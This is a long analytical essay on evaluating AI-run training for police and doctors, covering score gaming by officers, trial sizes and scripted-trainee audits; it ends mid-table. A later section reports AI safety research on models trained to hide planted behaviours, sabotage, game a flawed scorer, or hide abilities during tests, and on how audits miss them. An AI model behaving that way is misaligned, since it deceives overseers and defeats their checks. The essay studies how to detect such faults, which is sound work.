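A trainer can also change when trainees act without making them better at judging whether they should. Imagine junior doctors who practise on virtual patients with chest pain, most of whom are having a heart attack. Before the course, the doctors admit 90% of patients who are having one and 20% of those who aren't. Afterwards, the figures are 95% and 32%. In signal detection terms, their skill is the same (d′ is about 2.1 both times), but their threshold for admitting a patient has fallen.

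This course would look like a success if judged by missed heart attacks but a failure if judged by unnecessary admissions. The hospital may have wanted more caution, in which case the shift is the result it wanted. Senior doctors could settle whether the shift is a fault by writing down, before the course starts, which way the threshold for admitting patients should move and roughly how far. They would also need to test the trainees on equally difficult cases before and after the course.

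### Phrases and shared mistakes

Recruits who practise with a trainer that scores their words, like the one in Fort Worth, may pick up stock phrases. The best sign of this is how little their use of a phrase varies with the person's situation. If recruits say "that must be really hard" to 80% of people whose brother has died and 78% of people whose bicycle has disappeared, they are probably not responding to what happened to the person. Counting the phrases alone would not reveal the problem, because a high count looks like empathy.

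People under stress fall back on rehearsed wording, and some wording, such as a legal warning, should be the same for everyone. What the officer says after hearing an answer is a better guide to whether they were listening, because a listener will usually respond to what was said.

A mistake that most of a cohort shares is also suspicious. Suppose forty officers on a staff course plan an attack on a bridge, and 34 of them never ask who lives beside it. In earlier years, about ten officers made that mistake and the rest made others. An AI adjudicator that never reported civilian deaths could have caused this, but so could a new textbook, a persuasive lecturer or a badly worded exercise. If officers who missed the AI sessions make the mistake just as often, the AI probably isn't responsible. If the mistake appears at a second college soon after it starts using the same software, the AI is more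 likely to be responsible.

### Playing to the software

There is evidence that officers adapt to software that scores them. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomised trials of AI review of body-camera footage in two large US agencies. Substandard professionalism became less common in one agency, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), and highly professional encounters became more common in the other.

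The formula in the Truleo software gives officers professionalism points for using more than 25 words to explain something, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Some officers told researchers that they were deliberately following its rules.

Rewarding explanations has some support. NHPR also describes Stanford research on nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland, California, which found that stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. But an officer can reach 25 words by padding as well as by giving a driver a reason.

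Adams wondered whether it matters if officers have had no "true change of heart". It may not matter when software supervises them, since a driver who gets a proper explanation benefits whatever the officer's motive, and the department can leave the software running. It matters much more in training, because the trainer is gone when the course ends, and a pilot who checks for civilians only while a score is on the screen hasn't acquired the norm.

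Most people behave better when anyone is watching, so a change under observation isn't by itself evidence that the software taught the wrong objective. An agency could compare it with the change when a sergeant rides along. If officers improve in much the same ways in both cases, they are probably just self-conscious. If they improve only on what the software counts, they have learned to satisfy its measures.

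Watching officers secretly would give a cleaner comparison, but it can backfire. The Seattle police union learned from media reports in early 2023 that the department was trying Truleo, and the union's president accused the department of spying. The department cancelled the contract. Researchers could instead tell officers that some of their recordings will be rated, but not which behaviour will be counted.

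### Confidence

Overconfidence is easy to miss because many evaluations of AI trainers only ask trainees how prepared they feel. Suppose medical students expect to handle six out of ten angry relatives well, and examiners judge that they handle five well. After a month of practice with agreeable virtual patients, the students expect to handle nine well, but examiners judge that they handle six. The students have improved, but they now overestimate themselves by three relatives instead of one, and they may be less inclined to ask a senior colleague for help.

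A rise in trainees' confidence doesn't by itself show that the objective was wrong, since beginners can underrate themselves and practice may correct that. The evaluator has to ask trainees to predict how well they will perform, then test them and compare the results.

### Finding the cause

Even several signs together would not prove that the AI trainer caused them. A randomised trial is the best way to find out. Comparing the AI trainer with no training shows whether it has any effect, while comparing it with human teaching shows what changes when the AI replaces human teaching. To test a suspected fault, an agency could give both groups the same trainer with a single setting changed. For example, the characters in one group's training might calm down when they hear a listed phrase, while those in the other group's training calm down only when the recruit follows up on what they said.

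Recruits in the same academy will swap tips, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a real difference. Police researchers would also need to record who each recruit's first field training officer was, since the Dallas research linked that officer's habits to the recruit's later use of force.

If a department insists on training everybody, it can introduce the software in stages, as Indianapolis did with its de-escalation course, and choose at random which stations go first. A new policy or a violent summer affects both the stations that have started and those still waiting, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the software. The comparison ends when the last station starts, which makes slow changes hard to detect. Also, if the vendor updates the model during the rollout, the early and late stations will have had different trainers.

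Whichever design an agency chooses, it should test trainees again months later, with human role-players who don't know how each one trained. A test with the AI's own characters might measure only how well trainees handle those characters. Some role-players should be people who would find a stock phrase irritating, and a few scenes should call for immediate action, so that an officer who is always cautious can't pass.

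US policy now gives course providers a reason to do some of this. The Justice Department released national standards for de-escalation training on 5 August 2026. The standards call for tests before and after a course and a way to check whether officers still use the skills months later, according to R Street Institute's *Examining the DOJ’s National Standards for Law Enforcement De-Escalation Training* (2026). The department's COPS Office says all department funding for de-escalation and crisis response training must now go to certified programmes or courses.

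### How many officers would it take?

Use of force is the outcome people care about most, but it is rare, so a trial needs a great many encounters to detect a change. Suppose officers use force in 1.0% of encounters after ordinary training and 1.3% after training with an AI. This would be a serious change, an increase of nearly a third. The number of encounters needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

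where p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.013. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real increase of this size four times out of five. The answer is about 19,800 encounters per group.

That would be enough if every encounter were independent, but some officers use force more readily than others, so 200 encounters with one officer tell us less than one encounter with each of 200 officers. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by

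1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of encounters per officer and ρ, the intra-officer correlation, measures how alike one officer's encounters are. With m at 200 and ρ at only 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, so each group needs about 59,000 encounters, or some 300 officers. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Encounters per officer | Intra-officer correlation | Encounters per group | Officers per group |
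|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 19,800 | 99 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 59,000 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 218,000 | 218 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 217,000 | 1,084 |

Following the same officers for longer does little to reduce the number of officers needed. Five times as many encounters per officer cuts that number by only about a quarter, and with ρ at 0.01, no amount of extra data per officer would bring it below about 198.

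Smaller effects are much harder to detect. In Dallas, about 1.2 calls in 1,000 ended in force, and forceful field trainers were linked to a 12% rise in force. To detect a rise of that size, a two-group trial would need about 960,000 calls per group, even before allowing for differences between officers. So a small department that sees no significant change in force after buying an AI trainer has learned almost nothing about whether the trainer is safe.

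Role-play tests need far fewer people, because every trainee produces a score. About 63 trainees per group would be enough to detect, with the same power, a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' average scores. But the test can replace force records only if people who do badly with role-players also do badly on patrol, and an agency would have to establish that separately.

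The Dallas police department received a federal grant in 2023 for a trial that could use both kinds of evidence. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Virtual Reality Simulation to Enhance De-escalation Training for Police Officers*, the department and Southern Methodist University would randomise recruits between the standard de-escalation course and one with added VR, in which a dashboard shows recruits how they moved, decided and acted. Researchers would measure recruits' knowledge, skills and self-efficacy (belief in their own ability), then track their use of force in the field and their supervisors' reports.

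This combination could reveal several of the signs, such as confidence rising without skill. But Dallas trains only about 150 recruits a year, or 75 per group. That is enough for the role-play comparison above, though reaching 300 per group would take four years. The team also planned to update the simulator regularly during the project, so early and late recruits might get different training. No results appear to have been published yet.

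### Can software do the measuring?

Body cameras record far more encounters than people can watch, so software is an appealing way to judge whether training has worked. One candidate is TrustStat, made by the training company Polis Solutions. According to Undark (2024), the company's founder trained it on videos from "Good Stranger", a programme about how soldiers could keep encounters with civilians from escalating.

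In *Artificial intelligence in police research*, McLean, Rojek and Nix tested TrustStat on footage from the randomised trial in Virginia Beach. Human coders in that trial had watched hundreds of clips and noted whether officers repeated commands, showed empathy or tried to start a personal conversation. TrustStat rated the same footage for respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport, without information about who had taken the course.

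The two sets of ratings were weakly related. Officers who repeated commands got lower respect scores (correlation −0.38), and officers who showed more empathy got higher ones (0.22). Repeated commands account for about 14% of the variation in the respect score, and empathy for about 5%. Several of the human coders' measures had no apparent relation to anything TrustStat produced.

The clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when the coders noted empathy. McLean and colleagues think the score may measure directness or authority. If a department coached officers to raise their clarity scores, the officers might give more commands.

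TrustStat and the human coders both found that the course had improved communication. TrustStat rated trained officers as more respectful and calmer, with a better tone of voice, while the coders found that they repeated commands less and started more personal conversations. Polis designed both the course and the software, so the same idea of good policing may have shaped both. The coders' separate findings make it unlikely that the improvement was only in the software's scores. But use of force did not fall, so a better TrustStat score is not evidence of less force. Nix points out that use of force also depends on things like the type of call and the department's culture.

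When the researchers asked Polis how TrustStat generates its scores, the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets. McLean and colleagues conclude that such tools are best for a first pass, to find patterns for people to investigate. The secrecy is a serious obstacle for an agency looking for a wrong objective, because the agency can't tell which habits would raise the score without improving the encounter.

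*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a federally funded report, lists language cues behind TrustStat's ratings of procedural justice, which means treating people fairly and letting them have a say. The cues include word count, greetings, thanks and the number of questions an officer asks. An outsider can't tell from the list how much each cue counts toward a rating.

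Dolly and colleagues compared TrustStat's ratings of ten Dallas videos with those of 66 people, including police supervisors, academics and local residents. The median rating was 89.5 for TrustStat and between 90.5 and 93 for the three groups, and the differences were not significant. This is weak evidence for the report's conclusion that the software's judgements are equivalent to people's. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores, which makes similar medians much more likely. A test on ten videos could also miss a sizeable difference. Four of the report's ten listed authors work on TrustStat for Polis.

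The choice of videos also limits the result. The researchers left out videos with force, serious injury, traffic stops, heavy accents or noisy scenes. These are often the encounters where an agency most needs to know what officers have learned.

TrustStat and the human raters disagreed most about two videos of people in distress, one lying drunk on a pavement and the other in a mental health crisis. In the first, TrustStat rated the officer 17.2 for participation, or whether the person gets a say, while the three human groups gave averages between 11.3 and 11.5. The distressed people said little or nothing to the officers. Dolly and colleagues suggest that the software may be more sensitive to signs of involvement, or that people discount those signs because of tone and context. Another possibility is that TrustStat credits officers for asking questions even if nobody answers.

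### Coaching and judging with one tool

The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, is building TrustStat into its training. The National Policing Institute, which is helping to run and evaluate the project, describes three stages. In the first year, TrustStat and the office's instructors separately rate a sample of footage to set benchmarks. In the second, TrustStat's analysis guides coaching and changes to the courses. In the third, supervisors get procedures for reviewing the footage that TrustStat flags as significant. To see whether the training worked, the partners will compare footage from before and after it.

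The problem with using the same software to coach deputies and to judge the result is easy to see if we split its score into two parts:

score = quality of the encounter + quirks of the software

Coaching can raise a score by improving encounters or by teaching habits that the measure happens to reward. Suppose deputies learn that questions raise the participation score and start asking more of them, even to people too ill to reply. The average score rises and the comparison of footage shows an improvement, but the score alone can't show how much of the rise came from better encounters. A measure with different quirks could, because deputies haven't practised for it.

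Letting software choose which footage supervisors watch adds a further difficulty. If TrustStat misses a kind of mistake, supervisors may never see it.

The project will also collect data on use of force and community interactions, and the institute plans surveys, focus groups and observations. It could also ask people who haven't seen TrustStat's scores to rate a random sample of footage from before and after the coaching, including videos the software did not pick out. The project runs until September 2027 and has not published results. The National Policing Institute's *BWC Rapid Assessment* describes a 90-day review of footage that the institute offers to police agencies. The review uses TrustStat, so the institute has a stake in the answer.

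The people officers deal with can provide a more independent measure. The National Policing Institute's *Call for Research Partner* outlines a randomised trial of e-TRAIN, a phone-based trainer that turns body-camera clips into interactive exercises. The partner agency would have to send surveys to people who had contact with its officers. Someone who has just been fined may rate even a polite officer harshly, but random assignment should spread such people evenly between the groups.

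Researchers can also combine surveys like these with records of what officers did. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, a randomised trial in several cities, found that intensive training made officers' behaviour fairer and reduced arrests, and that residents perceived less police harassment and violence.

### Outcomes far from the street

Some evaluations measure something so distant from conduct that even a large improvement is weak evidence of what officers will do. *Beyond Human Actors* (2025) describes a de-escalation trainer that places officers in a virtual or partly virtual scene with AI characters. It reports that officers' race and gender bias fell by 50% on the implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures. Faster sorting of certain pairs suggests that people associate them more strongly.

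Only six officers took part. They took the test before and after using the trainer, with no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the trainer rather than from taking the test a second time. The study did not follow the officers back to work. The test measured how quickly they responded to pictures, not whether they decided to search somebody, so an officer's score could improve without any change in how the officer treated people.

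Washington State University's *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvement in WSU-led study* describes a controlled study, led by Lois James, of an implicit bias course in a single police department. It also gives a figure of 50%, but here that is the reduction in discrimination complaints against trained officers. Their behaviour toward homeless people improved somewhat compared with the control group. Complaints are an imperfect measure because many people who feel mistreated never make one, but they concern actual encounters between officers and the public.

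The six officers in the extended-reality study also found the AI characters fairly compliant compared with real people, even when they were supposed to be uncooperative. Whatever effect the trainer had on the officers' associations, it gave them little chance to practise treating someone fairly when that person made it difficult.

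## How can an AI-run curriculum be tested for the norms it teaches?

An agency can find many faults in an AI trainer by testing it before any recruit uses it and again whenever it changes. If the agency waits for faults to show up in trainees, some trainees will already be on patrol or on a ward. The procedure proposed here draws on education research, medicine and AI safety, and its police examples are invented.

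### Saying what would count as failure

To test the norms a curriculum teaches, the agency needs statements that a test could show to be false. "Officers should use force only when necessary" is sound policy, but it can't be tested until someone defines "necessary" for a given call. A testable statement for a police trainer might be: "In calls where nobody is in danger, a trainee who keeps talking outscores one who grabs the person in the first minute, in at least 95% of matched pairs of runs."

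A companion statement should cover the opposite fault, such as by saying that when a character attacks a bystander, a trainee who steps in at once should outscore one who keeps talking. A medical school could write that a student who stops to comfort a crying patient scores no lower than one who finishes the checklist.

The agency should settle these statements before it sees any results, because otherwise it will be tempted to set a standard that the trainer already meets. Writing them also reveals where instructors disagree about what they are teaching. But the statements can't cover a norm that nobody thought of, and comparing scores can't fully capture some norms, such as treating a suspect with dignity.

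### Listing the parts and counting the scenarios

The next step is to list the prompts, the scenarios, the scoring formula and the exact version of every model, since one training system may use several. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a voice-based virtual patient at a Beijing hospital. They used one company's model to write the patient's replies, another's to mark the students, and a third company's software to turn speech into text and back. Supervisors noticed that the speech recognition sometimes made errors with medical terms and fast talkers. A police recruit with an unfamiliar accent could lose points because of a similar error, and the prompt alone would not reveal the cause.

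Reading the list can expose some faults in minutes, such as a scoring formula that rewards speed, but it can't show how a model will fill in what the prompt leaves open. The agency will also need a contract that lets it see all these parts.

The agency should then compare the scenario mix with its field records. It could generate several hundred scenarios, record whether each one involves a weapon, who is armed and how it ends, and check the totals against its own calls. Instructors may want more danger than the records show, but they should be able to say how much more and why.

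Field records are also flawed, because they contain only what officers chose to write down. If officers searched one group more than others, the records will show more weapons found on that group. Counting armed characters is also not enough, because two courses with the same share of them can reward opposite conduct within their scenarios.

### Sending in scripted trainees

The agency can find out what the trainer rewards by using pairs of scripted trainees, which are people or programs that follow a fixed pattern of conduct. The two trainees in each pair meet the same character in the same call and differ only in what they do.

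Suppose a man is sitting in a bus shelter at night and won't leave. One scripted officer explains why she is there, asks what he needs, gives him time and warns him before doing anything else. The other gives two orders and grabs his arm after 40 seconds, before policy allows it. Both use the same voice and are equally polite, so accent and manners can't explain a difference in their scores.

The agency runs 100 such pairs, each based on a different call, and the patient, lawful officer outscores the hasty one in 62 of them. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 52% to 71%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the vendor could truthfully say that its trainer favours patience by a statistically significant margin.

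The trainer has still failed, because the standard was 95% and even the top of the interval is far below that. A trainer that ignored the officers' conduct and assigned the higher score at random would reach 50%.

The result looks worse from a recruit's point of view. Suppose a recruit tries each approach on five calls, and the results vary independently from call to call. Haste has about a 28% chance of giving the better result on at least three of the five, so in a class of 40, about eleven recruits would see haste come out ahead.

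The size of the score differences also matters. If the patient officer scores three points higher than the hasty officer on 62 calls and ten points lower on the other 38, the hasty officer has the higher average score.

### Tracing the cause

The agency can begin by sorting the pairs by type of character. Suppose the patient officer won 55 of the 60 calls in which the character answered promptly, but only seven of the 40 in which the character was confused, drunk or spoke little English. Patient conversations with those characters take longest, so a reward for speed may explain the losses.

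The agency then changes one part at a time. First, it scores the same 200 transcripts again without the points for speed. Because the conversations are identical, any difference in the scores must come from the change to the formula. If the patient officer still scores lower, the agency keeps the formula, rewrites the character's prompt and runs the pairs again. If that doesn't help, it keeps both and swaps the underlying model.

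Even if removing the speed points lifts the patient officer to 94 wins, the transcripts might still show confused characters going quiet and obeying as soon as the officer grabs them. Recruits could learn from this that grabbing works, even with no score on the screen. Somebody therefore has to read how the characters react as well as add up the marks.

After a repair, the agency needs new calls, because a vendor can fix the particular calls that failed without fixing the fault. Even 97 wins in 100 new pairs would give a confidence interval of about 92% to 99%, which doesn't show that the true rate is above 95%. With 485 wins in 500, the lower end of the interval would be just above 95%. Running 500 pairs would be a great deal of work with actors but not with software. The agency should also run the pairs that call for immediate force, in case the repair has made the trainer reward waiting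 in every situation.

Scripted trainees can only test conduct that somebody thought to script. They also can't show what recruits learn.

### Can a language model play the trainee?

A person can play both officers, but not a thousand times, and scripted lines soon stop fitting what the character says. So most agencies would probably have a language model play the trainee, but models are poor at playing learners.

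*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely language models imitate pupils, using about 2,000 real online conversations between maths tutors and middle school pupils. Each model read the conversation so far and wrote the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made a mistake, models given only a prompt made the same mistake about 1% to 3% of the time. Models trained further on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that same conversation did so only 19% of the time. The prompted models also gave too many correct answers and wrote tidy, punctuated sentences where a real pupil typed "yes".

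A language model can't forget what it knows, so when it plays a beginner, its errors tend to look like an expert's slips. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. It asks every builder to declare what the simulated learner knows, what causes its mistakes and how teaching changes it. Teachers also find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one message to the next, according to *StudentSim* (2026).

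Researchers have often skipped this kind of check. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half the studies of simulated learners reported no formal validation.

Testing a trainer for norms demands less than this research does, because the simulated hasty officer only has to be consistently hasty and doesn't have to make a real recruit's mistakes. That may still be hard for a model trained to be considerate, which might have the officer grab the man's arm and then apologise at length. As a check, the agency could ask instructors to sort unlabelled transcripts into patient and hasty. If they can't, the pairs aren't a valid test.

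Detailed instructions help a model imitate learners realistically. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 produced realistic patterns of programming mistakes only after researchers described the common ones and how often they occur. Police instructors could write a similar list of recruits' mistakes. The agency could also start from a real recruit's transcript and change only the moment being tested, which would keep the mumbling and false starts that a model leaves out.

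Researchers have already used simulated people to test clinical AI on a larger scale. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents, including ChatGPT and Character.AI, act as therapists for 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. This method, automated red teaming, uses software to probe a system for harmful behaviour before people rely on it. After each message from the therapist, the software updated ratings of the patient's state, such as hopelessness on a scale from 1 to 5, and then wrote the patient's reply. Between sessions, it wrote an account of the patient's week, including any relapse.

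Over 369 sessions, the method found AI therapists that affirmed patients' delusions and failed to de-escalate suicide risk. Anyone can check these failures in the transcripts. The simulated relapses are weaker evidence because they depend on a model's guess about how a patient would respond. A simulated recruit with a running score for the belief that "talking works" would have the same weakness. The score could suggest where to look, but it couldn't show that real recruits had changed their minds.

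### Changing only who the character is

The agency can use the same pairs to check whether the trainer teaches different norms for different people. It changes the character's race, sex or accent, keeps everything else the same, and compares the character's reactions, the trainee's score and the coach's advice. Of these three, Axon's test of stated race covered the character's reactions.

It is important to do this with both scripted officers. Suppose the scores come out as follows.

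| Character in the shelter | Patient officer | Hasty officer | Average | Cost of haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Black man | 76 | 64 | 70 | 12 |

A test that compared only average scores would find no difference. But recruits lose eight fewer points for haste when the man is Black, and weeks of practice might teach them that less patience is needed with Black men.

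Accent has to be tested with spoken audio, through the microphone and loudspeaker, because changing a word in the prompt won't test the speech recognition or the synthetic voice. Some differences in the results are legitimate. For example, an officer may need to find an interpreter for a character who speaks little English. The agency should write down which differences it expects before it runs the test, or it will be able to explain away any result.

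Swapping identities can't replace counting who plays which role across the scenarios, and it won't reveal a fault that affects everyone equally.

### Comparing the coach with experts

A coach's advice often concerns cases where the right answer is unclear, so the agency needs to compare it with the judgments of a panel of experts. Each expert should have the same material as the coach and judge the cases alone before the panel discusses them. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, physicians watched videos while GPT-4 had only transcripts and notes, which may partly explain why GPT-4 gave higher marks for physical examination.

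Suppose twelve experts judge 30 hard cases and largely agree on 20 of them. If the coach gives different advice on one of those 20, the agency should find out why. On the other ten, the experts split almost evenly, so no single answer from the coach can be called wrong. But if the coach takes the more forceful side in all ten, it has a leaning, since a coach without one would do that about once in 1,000 tries. An agency that reported only the panel's majority view would lose this information.

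Studies of AI marking show how much experts can disagree. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) compares the marks that two models and two educators gave to 40 patient interviews by junior doctors in Japan. Gao and colleagues compared a model's marks for 92 students with their supervisors' marks. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) compares two models with one physician on 12 encounters. All three studies report the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly and close to 0 when they hardly agree.

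| What the markers scored | Whose marks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 interviews in Japan, overall | GPT-5.2 and the educators' agreed marks | 0.04 |
| 40 interviews in Japan, overall | Gemini 3 Pro and the educators' agreed marks | 0.22 |
| 40 interviews in Japan, overall | The two educators, before conferring | 0.14 |
| 92 students in China, gathering information | DeepSeek-V3 and supervisors | 0.54 |
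| 92 students in China, communication | DeepSeek-V3 and supervisors | 0.29 |
| 12 students in the US, history-taking | ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro and a physician | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| 12 students in the US, diagnosis, plan and counselling | ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro and a physician | 0.61 to 0.83 |

In the Chinese and US studies, the models were better at checking whether a student had obtained a particular fact than at giving marks that required judgement. That is discouraging for testing norms, which mostly show in how a student talks to a patient and what the student decides to do. The figures aren't fully comparable, because agreement looks lower when all the trainees get similar marks, and supervisors gave half the Chinese students 94 or more out of 100.

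Human marks also vary with the marker. One of the Japanese educators marked more than a point higher than the other, on average, on a six-point scale. In the Chinese study, differences between supervisors accounted for 37% of the variation in total marks left unexplained by the model's marks and the choice of case. For communication marks, the figure was 52%. Markers can agree when the task is narrow enough. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, agreement between human markers of written medical answers was 0.90 to 0.92.

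The correlation of 0.04 shows that GPT-5.2 applied a different standard from the educators when marking the junior doctors, though it doesn't prove that the model was wrong. GPT-5.2 marked them 1.5 points lower on average and also ranked them differently. The gap was widest for managing the patient's care, where GPT-5.2 gave 2.9 and the educators 5.2. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest that the models may have required more of the plan to be spelled out. If so, a student who practised with such a marker might learn to order more tests, though nobody has checked.

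An AI coach can also cover every point on an approved list and still miss something important that the list omits. *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's feedback on 20 neurology cases with that of experts. On history and examination, the model mentioned the cases' key learning points every time, while the experts did so 65% of the time. The experts had the key points too, but the model's prompt told it to check the students' work against them. If the list had left out telling a frightened patient what would happen next, the model would probably have left it out too and still scored perfectly. The panel should therefore judge the cases without the vendor's list.

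### Testing real trainees and retesting after updates

All these steps test the trainer. To find out whether its scores reflect performance outside the software, the agency has to compare them with a held-out measure of how real trainees perform. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* with 473 Chinese medical students, who practised taking histories from AI patients and then took a practical exam with human actors. The examiners couldn't see the AI's scores.

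Students who scored higher in practice tended to score higher in the exam, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The link held for men and women, and for students whose exam patient had a complaint that none of the practice cases covered. It was about half as strong for communication as for the content of the history, which isn't surprising because the AI's scores focused on content. A school that wanted to know how its students treat patients would learn little from the AI's scores.

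Selection could explain this correlation, since able or conscientious students may do well at both. A shared fault could also explain it, because the exam and the AI trainer will produce similar scores if both reward finishing the checklist.

Zhang and colleagues kept the same model versions throughout their study. Outside research, vendors update their models, and a result from before an update may not apply after it. Hirosawa's team had earlier found that GPT-4 gave medical students higher marks than physicians did in four of six areas. With GPT-5.2, the marks were too low in all six. The first study involved students and the second junior doctors, so the change of model may not fully explain the difference. Still, if a school had been lowering GPT-4's marks to correct them, doing the same with GPT-5.2 would have made marks that were already too low even lower.

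After each update, the agency can have the new version re-mark stored transcripts, which is quick and shows exactly whose marks have changed. The agency then has to rerun the scripted pairs, because the characters may have changed too. It should keep some calls secret so that the vendor can't tune the trainer to pass.

### Looking for objectives that nobody wrote down

Many AI trainers are general-purpose models with a prompt and a formula that people can read. But a vendor may have trained the model further, perhaps on instructors' ratings, and any leaning the model learned from that won't appear in the prompt. AI safety researchers have recently developed methods for finding such hidden objectives.

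In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the most effective tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue. The results varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour.

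In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to make models describe what they had learned. They trained it using hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models not used in the training. On the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their own runs.

They also tested it on a model with dozens of planted habits, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from a flawed scoring system. The model reported 16 of 52 habits but never mentioned the aim. A police agency might similarly learn that its AI trainer praises short calls and certain phrases, but not why. That would still be useful, since the agency could use scripted trainees to test each habit separately.

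The add-on needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A police department that uses a model over the internet doesn't have them, so it would have to rely on the developer or could only question the model. The same limitation applies to tools that read a model's internal activity, such as the one Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which puts that activity into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that these tools can also fail, because a model trained to read another's activity can develop blind spots for the information it should reveal.

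Evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI investigator caught three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. An AI police trainer with a slight preference for speed probably isn't hiding anything either, but its fault would be much less obvious than sabotage.

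An agency may benefit most from testing its own auditors. The blog post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes auditing games, in which one team plants a known fault and another tries to find it. An agency could ask the vendor for four copies of the trainer, two with an altered prompt or formula. If its auditors can't pick out those two, their approval of the original means very little. Steenstra and colleagues similarly suggest including deliberately harmful AI therapists for comparison.

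### When the trainer behaves differently under test

An AI trainer can pass every test and then treat recruits differently. The usual reasons are probably mundane. The vendor may have supplied a different version for testing, or the scripted trainees may have typed clear sentences, while real recruits mumble.

A model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Shenoy and colleagues describe an auditing game in which one team trained models to hide their abilities during tests, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy's add-on did somewhat better. With it attached, 33% of the answers from two of these models described the model as hiding abilities, but so did 16% of the answers from models that weren't hiding any. One such answer therefore wouldn't be enough to show that an AI trainer is hiding abilities.

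Some faults appear only in rare conditions, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can reliably find them. Suppose an AI trainer rewarded force only when a character mentioned a particular religion, and that happened in one conversation in 1,000. A set of 100 test runs would have about a 10% chance of including such a conversation.

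The agency can make its tests harder to recognise by having scripted trainees use ordinary recruit accounts, speak aloud and log in at the times when recruits practise. It can also compare the tests with real sessions in which a recruit was patient or hasty. If hasty recruits average 75 in real sessions and hasty scripts average 50 in tests, some unidentified difference between the two settings is affecting the results.

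### When the auditor shares the trainer's model

The same model might play both the man in the bus shelter and the officer who grabs him, and then audit the transcript. If that model tends to portray people as calmer once somebody takes charge, it may write the scene that way and then fail to flag it in the audit.

This kind of overlap is easy to create. Steenstra and colleagues ran all their simulated patients on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the therapists they tested included a Gemini agent. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that when developers use a flawed simulated student to both train and evaluate a tutor, the flaws harm both steps. Some inspection tools overlap with their subject by design. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the inspecting model and the inspected model share all their weights, apart from a small add-on to each.

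Suppose the AI trainer's grader and the auditor each miss one unlawful grab in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one in 100 gets past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same cases, one in ten gets past both.

Using another company's model as the checker should help, but the two models may still make the same errors. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both marked the junior doctors lower than the educators did in all six areas, so a school that used one to check the other might have concluded that its doctors were weak. People who know the work should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the software passed.

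## Who decides which norms are taught, and who may check?

Reading an AI trainer's transcripts does little good unless the reader can change the trainer or persuade someone who can. At least four parties shape what it teaches. A model company, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying model and influences what it will refuse to do. A training vendor writes the prompts and the scoring formula. The agency or school chooses the product and sets the policy trainees are supposed to learn. An instructor adjusts the settings before each session. One person can do several of these jobs, as Army War College instructors did when they ran war games on their own subscriptions.

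### When the rules conflict

Suppose a police academy wants recruits to practise talking to a man who is alone at home, unarmed and threatening to kill himself. Each party has a sensible rule.

| Who sets the rule | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
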